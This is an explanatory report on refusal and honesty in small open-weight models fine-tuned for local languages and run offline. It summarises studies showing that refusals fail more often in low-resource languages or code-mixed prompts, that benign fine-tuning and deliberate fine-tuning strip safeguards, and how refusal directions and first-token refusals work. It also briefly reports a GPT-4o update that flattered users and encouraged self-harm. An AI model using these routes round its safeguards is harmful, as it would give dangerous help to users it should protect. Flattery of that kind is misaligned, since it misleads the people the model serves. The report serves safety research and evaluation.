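# Refusal and honesty in small open models fine-tuned for local languages and run offline

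## From a released model to an offline assistant in a local language

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer (the organisation that trained the model) adjusted until the predictions were good. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

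In this report, a small model has roughly 0.5 to 8 billion weights and can run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. Companies, universities and health organisations train such models further on a language that commercial services handle badly, compress them, and install them on devices that need no network. Before release, the developer usually trains the model to decline harmful requests and to acknowledge when it lacks the information to answer. The model may no longer do either when a nurse or a pupil uses the app, and the developer cannot check.

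### Why people want them

Language is the most obvious reason. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but fewer than 100 have enough digital text to contribute much to training, according to *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), a Microsoft project by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026). They give the example of Malawi, where English is an official language but fewer than 4% of people speak it. In daily life, people there largely use Chichewa and other local languages.

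Connectivity, cost and privacy are all reasons to run a model offline. Crane AI Labs, a company that builds offline models for Sub-Saharan Africa, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Google model for Swahili and put it in a phone app. In Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, co-founder Kato Steven Mubiru says each answer costs close to nothing because the phone does the computing, and suggests this may be the only affordable option for a free consumer app in Africa. Running the model on the phone also means a patient's question need never leave it. In *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries*, Stan (2026) reports that Paschal Donohoe of the World Bank argued that compact local-language models on phones could speed up growth.

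Developers have started to build models specifically for this market. Cohere trained Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that covers 70 languages and comes in five versions, three of them specialised by region (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, *Tiny Aya*, 2026).

Some of the best-documented offline health tools do not yet work in the local language. Crane AI Labs built EaseHealth, an Android app that helps health workers in rural Uganda reason through cases in maternal health, malaria, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes a five-day field test with 268 health workers across 15 health facilities, who recorded at least 87 assessments, all offline. Support for local languages was still planned. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device assistant for nurses and midwives in Swahili-speaking Zanzibar that works only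 in English. Its builders treat a validated Swahili version as a precondition for field use.

### What safety training puts into the weights

A developer trains a model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, including harmful requests. The developer then trains it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Refusal means declining a harmful request, as distinct from failing to understand it. Often, people or other models then compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable.

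A model is honest, in the sense used here, if it indicates which questions it can't answer reliably. It is accurate if its answers are correct. A model that answers four out of ten malaria questions correctly and responds "I'm not sure" to the other six is honest but not very useful. Another model might answer nine correctly, which is far more accurate, but mislead the user by giving a false tenth answer in the same confident tone. One way to train honesty is to find questions that the model gets wrong, or answers differently each time, and train it to express doubt on them. Those questions vary between models and can change with further training, so later training can make the honesty training out of date.

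Neither behaviour has a compartment of its own. Both depend on the same weights that produce grammar and arithmetic, and further training can move any of them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write its objective as maximising, over all the examples,

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th piece of the desired answer, and P is the probability that the model assigns to that piece given everything before it. If every example is a Chichewa farming question with a helpful answer, the sum contains no term for refusing anything. Training may happen to leave refusal alone, but the objective gives it no reason to. Measured losses range widely.

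### The path, step by step

This section uses Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as its example. Microsoft researchers documented its training in Chichewa. The best record of running such a model on a device is EaseHealth, which uses MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same size.

The adapter, meaning the person or group that will change the model, downloads the weight files from a hub such as Hugging Face and accepts a licence. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*, for instance, sets a non-commercial licence and an acceptable-use policy. The model's developer mostly learns only how many times the files were downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show what anyone did with the files.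 After the download, the developer sees only what other people choose to publish or report.

The next step is to teach the model the language. Zamir and colleagues did this through continued pretraining, which means more training in next-word prediction, now on text in the target language. They gathered about 433 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a third from real Chichewa text, a third from English text machine-translated into Chichewa, and a third from English text. A larger model rewrote the text to clean it up. After four passes through it, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on Chichewa benchmarks rose from about 40 to about 52, slightly above the score of an unadapted Gemma model three times its size. The team then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers in Chichewa and English.

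They started from Google's base model rather than its chat version, so the model they trained lacked any refusal training Google had given the chat version. After training, they restored some of the chat version's behaviour by blending its weights with those of their own model. Anyone who adapts a base model without this step ships a model with only the safety behaviour that their own training examples happened to teach.

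Training every weight takes serious hardware, and many adapters use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, instead. Hu and colleagues leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition to them. For one weight matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. It does not change.
- B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. These two hold all the numbers that training adjusts.
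- r, the rank, is a small number that the adapter picks, far below d and k.
- α is a constant that sets how strongly the addition counts.
- W′ is the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses.

B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original on the first training step. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix holds 16 million numbers, while B and A with r = 16 together hold 128,000, or 0.8% as many. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

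LoRA needs fewer resources than full training, but it performed worse when Zamir and colleagues tried it on Chichewa. Its average score rose from 43.6 at rank 64 to 49.6 at rank 512, while full training reached 51.8. Although W stays frozen, the model computes with W′, so even a small addition can change how it responds to a harmful request.

The next step is merging, which can mean two things. Someone who fine-tuned with LoRA can add (α/r)BA to W and save the sum as an ordinary weight file. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and anyone who still has the separate LoRA weights can subtract them again. Merging can also mean blending two whole models, as in the Chichewa project. Both methods produce a single file, and its recipient cannot tell by looking at it what the training did.

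Then the file has to fit on the device. Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. In a common scheme the software takes a block of, say, 32 weights, stores one scale for the whole block, and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. For a 4-billion-parameter model the arithmetic is:

- at 16 bits per weight, 4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 8 billion bytes, or about 8 GB;
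- at 4 bits per weight, 4 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 billion bytes, or about 2 GB.

The scales add half a bit per weight if each takes 16 bits, which brings the total to about 2.25 GB. The phone also needs memory for the conversation, the app and the operating system, so an 8 GB phone cannot hold the 16-bit version. EaseHealth's quantized model ran on Samsung phones with 8 GB of memory but took 40 seconds to answer, even once loaded. Most of the health workers' own phones had too little memory for it, so Crane AI Labs is looking for ways to compress it further. HelpMum Africa reports in *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) that its maternal-health assistant answered in a median of 14.3 seconds on a 6 GB phone. Rounding changes every layer a little, and its effect on safeguards needs to be examined separately.

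Whoever fine-tuned the model, or someone else, then packages it for offline use. Crane AI Labs converted its Swahili model to one format for its phone app and another for PCs, at 4 and 8 bits, so people could load it in free programs such as LM Studio and Ollama. Google DeepMind reports translation scores for the finished model but no refusal test.

In the final stage, someone types a question and the phone answers without anyone else involved. An app maker can arrange for some later contact. HelpMum Africa's app, for example, synchronises when the phone reconnects. But any such contact is with the app maker, and the developer of the underlying model hears nothing unless somebody writes to them.

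### What a hosted service could have done

Cohere offers the same instruction-tuned Tiny Aya models as a service on its own computers and, according to its *Tiny Aya* documentation, as downloadable files, including some that are already quantized. A company that hosts a model has controls that it lacks when people run a downloaded copy.

- It can filter. A second program screens requests and answers and blocks the bad ones. A developer can publish such a filter alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for users to disable, and a well-meaning adapter with 2 GB to spare may never install it.
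- It can log. A host sees patterns of abuse and can often trace them to a source. It can also notice a run of dangerous medical answers in one language, which matters more for the people this technology is meant to serve.
- It can patch. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI put the previous version back. With open weights, as Tse and colleagues observe, a fix reaches only those who choose to adopt it. A phone that is rarely online may not get it even then.
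- It can suspend an account. An offline model has no accounts.
- It can withdraw the model. A developer can take open weights off a hub, and every existing copy goes on working.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that once the weights are out it can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that other organisations may have to rebuild the safeguards included in its hosted products. Some organisations do add safeguards. EaseHealth gives no dosage advice and attaches a confidence score to every assessment. Crane AI Labs credits its prompts and safety filtering with cutting invented content by 62%, though this is the company's own figure and describes only one careful team. The missing log also gives people the privacy they wanted, so it would be odd to count it purely as a loss.

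### Erosion, removal and lack of ability

A harmful or overconfident answer from an offline model can have quite different causes, and the remedies differ as well.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the adapter uses harmless data for a harmless purpose. Tse and colleagues list this among accident risks and note that ordinary, widely used datasets can cause it. The adapter may not know it has happened. Deliberate removal is also common: Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that any safeguard fails given enough data and training, so protection can at most make deliberate removal harder. An adapter who weakens refusal by accident isn't trying to defeat the safeguards, so a quick test that reveals the damage, or a training recipe that avoids it, might be enough.

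Lack of ability is the easiest of these to misread, because it can look like safety. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, written by a group of volunteers, tested this by giving Tiny Aya harmful prompts that mixed English with another language, such as Hindi, the way bilingual people talk. Before any fine-tuning, a simple safe-or-unsafe count would have rated 96% of the model's responses safe, but only 66% were real refusals. In about 30%, the model was confused and replied in the wrong language, translated the prompt or produced nonsense. The project was small and used a language model as the judge, so the exact split deserves some caution, but the share of confused responses is plainly not negligible.

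The same problem applies to honesty, since a garbled reply is not an admission of ignorance. It also complicates any before-and-after comparison of a local-language model. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. Fine-tuning that improves a model's Hindi could raise that rate simply because the model can now process requests it previously couldn't, even if the training weakened none of its refusals.

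## How well refusal works in low-resource languages before any adaptation

Measuring whether fine-tuning weakened a model's refusal in Hausa requires knowing how often the model refused in Hausa beforehand. Developers mostly test refusal in English, so their published figures rarely include this rate. In low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training, models often refuse far less than in English, even before fine-tuning.

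A language can be low-resource even if many people speak it. Yoruba, for example, has about 47 million native speakers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and names uneven pretraining coverage as the main cause of the safety gap between low- and high-resource languages. Among the early results it describes, Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that harmful requests got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, against less than 15% for high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues (2024) also studied users who weren't trying to evade refusals, and estimated that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

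### How often models refuse

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the upper limit for a laptop. They gave each model the same 572 harmful requests in 23 languages and used GPT-4o mini to judge which answers were refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

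| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 22.9 | 4.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 9.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 86.2 | 72.7 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the three models, refusal fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. The models differed widely, with Gemma refusing Amharic requests about 16 times as often as Qwen. Qwen's Yoruba result is also weaker than it looks, because the model refused 39.8% of *harmless* Yoruba requests too and so barely distinguished them from harmful ones.

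Two other benchmarks also suggest that refusal is weaker in low-resource languages, though neither isolates refusal as well. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model hosted by Google, in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has roughly 2 million speakers.

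The direction is plausible, but the size of the gap isn't reliable. There were only 14 requests per language, so a single answer moves the rate by seven points. The English requests were blunt, while many of the others came wrapped in a story, a role or a historical pretext, so the comparison mixes language with framing. Faruna's scoring program also looked for English phrases such as "I cannot". It would have counted a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance unless the answer was very short. (The paper's "drift" scores are plain differences between refusal rates and don't follow its own formula, so the rates are the better guide.)

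For Indonesia, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, wrote 500 test prompts in formal Indonesian and produced matching versions in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, which native speakers corrected. They tested ten models, leaving out languages that a model doesn't support. These are the percentages of unsafe answers for the models they tested in at least one local language:

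| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | not tested |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

Only the two commercial models attempted Minangkabau. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 19.2% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 9.6% of the time.

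"Unsafe" covers more than failure to refuse, such as presenting the supernatural as established science or giving one version of a disputed historical event as settled. The table also has no English column. Still, SahabatAI, which was built for Indonesia, gives unsafe answers two and a half times as often in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian. Sailor2 does badly in every language tested, so language probably isn't its main problem. SahabatAI, SEA-LION, SeaLLMs and Sailor2 are all regional models that an Indonesian developer might well choose to adapt.

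### The refusal direction

A model that refuses a request in English might carry out the same request in Twi because it doesn't understand the Twi. It might also understand the request, and even detect that it is harmful, but still not refuse. Researchers usually call this second possibility a routing failure and study it by examining the model's internal activations.

As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a surprisingly simple feature of these numbers largely governs refusal. Take the activations for many harmful requests at one layer and average them, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

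r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is the average activation at the end of the request, and r is the refusal direction. A new request's score measures how far its activations lie along r, and the model tends to refuse requests with high scores. The link is causal, since the model refuses more when researchers strengthen this component as the model runs, and less when they weaken it.

If developers teach refusal mostly in English, the model may learn to refuse when its activations shift far enough in the direction that harmful English requests push them. A harmful request in Hausa may not shift them far enough to trigger a refusal.

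Whether languages share one refusal direction is a matter of dispute. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), took the direction from English and tested whether it also controlled refusal in other languages. They then repeated the test with directions from three other languages in which the model refuses reliably. The transfer was nearly complete. But of their 14 languages, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource, as Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*

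Ivanova repeated the work on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut the failures to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had much less influence on refusal in English and Belarusian, and none of the expected influence in their own languages.

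Refusal therefore transfers to different degrees in different languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may help explain why refusal in Belarusian is more like refusal in English than in Tajik, but Ivanova's experiment doesn't test that. The experiment also covers only one model, which is too large for most phones.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

The most detailed study of African languages is *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026). The team machine-translated an existing English set of questions that a model shouldn't answer into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected these literal translations, then rewrote each one the way people in their community would put it. Each pair had the same harmful intent but different wording, so the team could test whether cultural phrasing was causing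 refusals to fail.

For each language they computed the shift from harmless to harmful requests, just as for r above, and asked how much of the English shift it reproduces:

retained signal = (r_English · r_local) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a large number if they point the same way. For Swahili in Llama, the sum is 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or about 27%. A score of 100% would mean that harmful requests in the local language move the model along the English refusal direction as far as English ones do. A negative score means they move it slightly the other way. These are the percentages for the literal translations, halfway or slightly more than halfway through each model:

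| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the twelve pairs are below 10%. The localized wording changed each score by at most about three points, so cultural phrasing explains little of the loss at this layer.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful meaning but that this doesn't trigger a refusal. As partial support, they report a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between literal and localized prompts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But both prompts are in the same language, so this shows only that the model represents two Twi versions of a question similarly, which it could do without encoding what either one means. The similarity between English and the local language would be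 a better test, and it is mostly near zero.

Some of each measured shift may also reflect the type of text rather than harm, because the harmless prompts came from a different collection for nearly every language. The team acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and that the way the models break Amharic into many fragments probably distorts the measurements.

For both wordings, the models had an estimated chance of about 1% of beginning an answer with a standard refusal phrase. That is very low, but the measure misses refusals that use unexpected words or the wrong language.

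### Is the signal missing or just weak?

Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence for the routing explanation, and they qualify the African result. They built their direction from ten high-resource languages combined and tested whether it could separate harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These included some languages in which the model rarely refused.

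The scores for harmful requests had shifted downwards, though. Broadly, harmful Swahili requests still scored above harmless ones, but fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. This can fit with a retained signal of only a few per cent, because a faint signal can still rank requests correctly. Oppong and colleagues measured how strong the English signal was, whereas Aziz's team measured whether the ranking survived.

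The two studies used the same Llama and Qwen models and both covered Swahili and Amharic, so their results can be roughly cross-checked. In Swahili, Llama retained 27% of the English signal and refused 38.6% of harmful requests. In Amharic, its retained signal was negative and it refused 9.8%. But Qwen retained almost none of the English signal in Swahili and still refused 22.9%, so the retained signal doesn't fully explain refusal rates.

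Routing can't be the whole explanation either. Aziz's team built a small switch that strengthens the signal whenever a request looks harmful, and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. Refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. This suggests that the models had some usable information about harm in these languages. But they still failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests. In Qwen, the switch had correctly flagged most of these and strengthened the signal, but the model answered them anyway.

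### Answers that are neither refusal nor compliance

The models' responses make these results harder to interpret. When Oppong and colleagues gave Qwen a harmful request in Twi, it responded with an apology in French, which included the statement that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral answered an Amharic question with strings of characters that aren't real Amharic words. Their main example of a model that plainly understands a harmful request and complies is a Swahili exchange about stolen goods, but the note beside it describes the model as having only a "limited understanding" of the prompt.

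In Cohere Labs' test of Tiny Aya, such answers were counted separately as "confused". Seven volunteers generated harmful prompts from recent news about topics such as fraud, privacy abuse and violent crime. The prompts mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked them. A safe-or-unsafe count would have rated the unmodified model 96% safe, although only 66% of its answers were real refusals. The result is preliminary, as the team had too little computing power to repeat the work across several model families. Its explanation, that mixed-language prompts fall outside the region where the refusal signal is reliable, is still a hypothesis.

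The category matters well beyond Tiny Aya because studies score confused answers differently. Aziz and colleagues, like Ivanova, count refusals, so an answer in garbled Tajik counts against the model. Studies that count harmful content score the same answer as safe. The same model can therefore look dangerous in one paper and safe in another if it has a poor grasp of the language.

A garbled reply isn't a refusal, whether the request was harmful or harmless, and this weakens one of Aziz's arguments. Aziz notes that the models seldom refused harmless requests in low-resource languages, and takes this as a sign that the failure is specific to harmful ones. In four of these languages, however, the three models scored between 23% and 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. A knowledge test is harder than understanding a request, but these scores don't suggest fluency,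 and the models probably failed to refuse some harmful requests because they didn't understand them.

### When models comply less in the local language

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, sizes that people run on phones, with 440 harmful prompts in English and eight other languages. Before any fine-tuning, the models mostly complied less in the other languages than in English, the opposite of what we would expect if low-resource languages weakened refusal. Compliance often rose after harmless fine-tuning, and the team suggests that the models may simply have become better at the language.

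Hawkins and colleagues offer inability only as a possible explanation. It is more convincing for Irish or Tagalog than for Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, which were also on the list and have plenty of training text.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this more directly in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help fulfil it. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then decline to assist. The language of the requests varied, but the pages were always in English. In a separate test, they asked each model to summarise the goal of each request in English, to check whether it understood the request.

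Four of the models were open-weight, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Once they had fetched the page, they gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time for English requests and 52.7% of the time for requests in the low-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop in harmful answers doesn't show that the models were safer in those languages.

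They then separated the requests each model had understood from those it hadn't, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On the understood requests, harmful answers held roughly steady, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the low-resource languages. On the others they dropped from 63.8% to 53.7%. This is what the inability explanation predicts. (Harm probably stayed as high as 53.7% because the page was in English, so a model could pass on its contents without having understood the question.)

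Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 40.0% of the English requests for which it fetched the page, but to only 10.8% of the Swahili ones. For Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, the rate was higher in Swahili, at 73.9% compared with 63.3% in English. The smaller model would seem to have excellent safeguards in Swahili if we looked only at harmful answers.

The four smaller models also fetched the page for more of the harmful requests in the low-resource languages (92.1%) than in English (61.7%). As a result, the share of requests that ended in harmful help was significantly higher in Swahili and Haitian Creole than in English, even though each fetched page was less likely to lead to such help.

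These results may not fully carry over to offline use, because a phone with no connection can't fetch web pages, and a model without a helpful page would have less harmful information to pass on. Automated judges did the scoring, and no native speaker checked the harm labels for the four low-resource languages. The team also measured comprehension and harm in separate runs, so the link between them is a correlation. Even so, inability clearly accounts for a good part of the apparent safety of small models.

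### What fluency might do to this apparent safety

An adapter is meant to help a model understand a language it handles poorly. If one taught Tiny Aya to handle mixed Hindi and English perfectly, the model's confused answers to harmful requests would become refusals or compliance. If they all became refusals, it would refuse about 96% of harmful requests. If they all became compliance, it would carry out about a third, up from about 4%. Cohere Labs' volunteers say they cannot predict which would happen.

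Results from larger models, which already understand more, hint at whether refusal improves with comprehension. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, the two open-weight models of 27 to 31 billion parameters and the four commercial ones identified the goal of 60% to 95% of requests in the low-resource languages. Yet harmful answers after fetching the page were more common in those languages than in English (62.8% against 56.0% for the open-weight models, and 60.7% against 46.5% for the commercial ones). Better comprehension did not bring refusal up to the English level. SahabatAI's results are consistent with this, since it mostly answered Sundanese prompts in Sundanese, but more than a third of its answers were unsafe. These models differ from small ones in many ways besides fluency, so their results can't show what would happen to a particular small model as it learns a language.

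Some open models refuse most harmful requests in low-resource languages without any local adaptation. In Aziz's tests, Gemma 2 refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives results for newer models in many languages, including two versions of Apertus with 8 billion parameters. In Belarusian, harmful requests succeeded 21.4% of the time with the earlier version and 0.9% with version 1.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with almost no harmful requests, but it also refused many harmless ones in every language.

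In Amharic, harmful requests succeeded 17.2% of the time with the newer Apertus, up from 3.8% with the older one. The newer model's refusal may be weaker, or it may understand requests that confused the older model. Only a separate count of confused answers could distinguish these explanations.

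## How harmless fine-tuning in a local language changes refusal

Researchers call fine-tuning benign when the data contains nothing harmful and nobody means to weaken the model's safeguards. A small model fine-tuned this way in Hindi may still refuse less afterwards, sometimes much less, both in Hindi and in other languages.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to wide attention with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general English instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The increases were somewhat smaller with Dolly.

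The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so careless training wasn't the cause. However, harm generally increased when the team raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, or used fewer examples per step. They suggested that the model might be losing what it learned in safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. Later work has tried to explain the effect more precisely.

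### Refusal in the opening words

Refusals tend to start in the same few ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining that, in ordinary text, an apology like that is rarely followed by the help someone asked for.

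Safety training can therefore succeed while changing very little. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

If training cuts the chance of starting a harmful answer from 0.7 to 0.001 but leaves the chance of continuing one at 0.9, harmful answers almost disappear. The team saw roughly this pattern when they compared the safety-trained and base models' predictions along harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

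Harmless examples can weaken refusal at the start of a response, because nearly all of them open by answering the question. The team's best evidence comes from training that protected the opening. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions over the first five tokens, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. When they trained the model to write database queries, the rate was 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B never exceeded 2.9% in ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks, so there was almost no damage for the penalty to prevent.

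How deep refusal goes into an answer depends on how the developer trained the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method with one that introduces the training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Shallow refusal seems to result from common training methods, which developers could change.

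### A few sensitive directions

Other researchers look for the cause in the weights. All of a model's weights together can be treated as one point in a space with billions of dimensions, and fine-tuning moves that point. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety behaviour is sensitive to movement in only a few directions. For a small move Δθ, they approximate the damage as:

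damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix, F, is a table of numbers that measure how sharply the model's safe answers change as the weights move in each direction. If F is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the weights by 0.1 does damage of 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second.

At first sight this makes harmless fine-tuning look safe. If ten directions out of four billion matter, a random move puts on average one part in 400 million of its squared length into them. Springer and colleagues reply that training doesn't move at random, or in a straight line. Even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's objective can bend the path into them. Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of that movement:

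damage ≥ constant × λ(γt²)² = constant × λγ²t⁴

t is training time, γ measures how strongly the path bends, and λ measures how sharply safety responds. Doubling the training time makes this lower bound 16 times as large, which could explain why refusal sometimes seems intact and then fails abruptly. The result applies only early in training and assumes the model starts out matching its developer's safety aims exactly, so it isn't a reliable forecast for a particular model.

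Some direct evidence suggests that only a few directions in a model's weights matter for refusal. According to *Safety at One Shot* (2026), quite different refusal examples push the weights in almost the same direction. *LoX* (2025) defines the sensitive directions as the main ones in which safety training moved the base model's weights, and proposes that fine-tuning undoes some of that movement. Protective methods such as SafeLoRA build on a similar idea.

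But in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate safety region in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. The two findings could both be true if refusal depends on a few directions that the model also uses for other things. In that case, keeping an adapter from changing those directions would also make it harder for the model to learn Hindi.

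### Shifted or erased

Harmless fine-tuning probably doesn't erase refusal, since very little data can restore it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same examples did similar damage to versions they had given extra safety training, but ten safety examples brought harmful answers in those versions back to 0%. Even after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

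The team also tracked the scores of typical refusal and compliance words from layer to layer. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This resembles the routing failure that researchers suspect in low-resource languages, where a model detects harm but doesn't refuse.

A different measurement supports the same conclusion. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) mapped how Llama 3 8B's prediction error changes as its weights move in chosen directions. Fine-tuning altered this map by 20.37% for general text but by only 1.46% for harmful content.

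Two of Guo's other experiments are less convincing. In one, the team copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance words. But the final layer almost directly determines the next word, so this comes close to copying the answer. In the other, they made a damaged model begin its answers with "I'm sorry", and harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. They take this as a sign that safety-relevant knowledge survived, but a base model with no safety training showed a similarly large improvement in Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiment, so the test can't show that anything added by safety training remains. The quick recovery from ten examples is better evidence, although it would help to know how fast a base model learns to refuse from the same ten.

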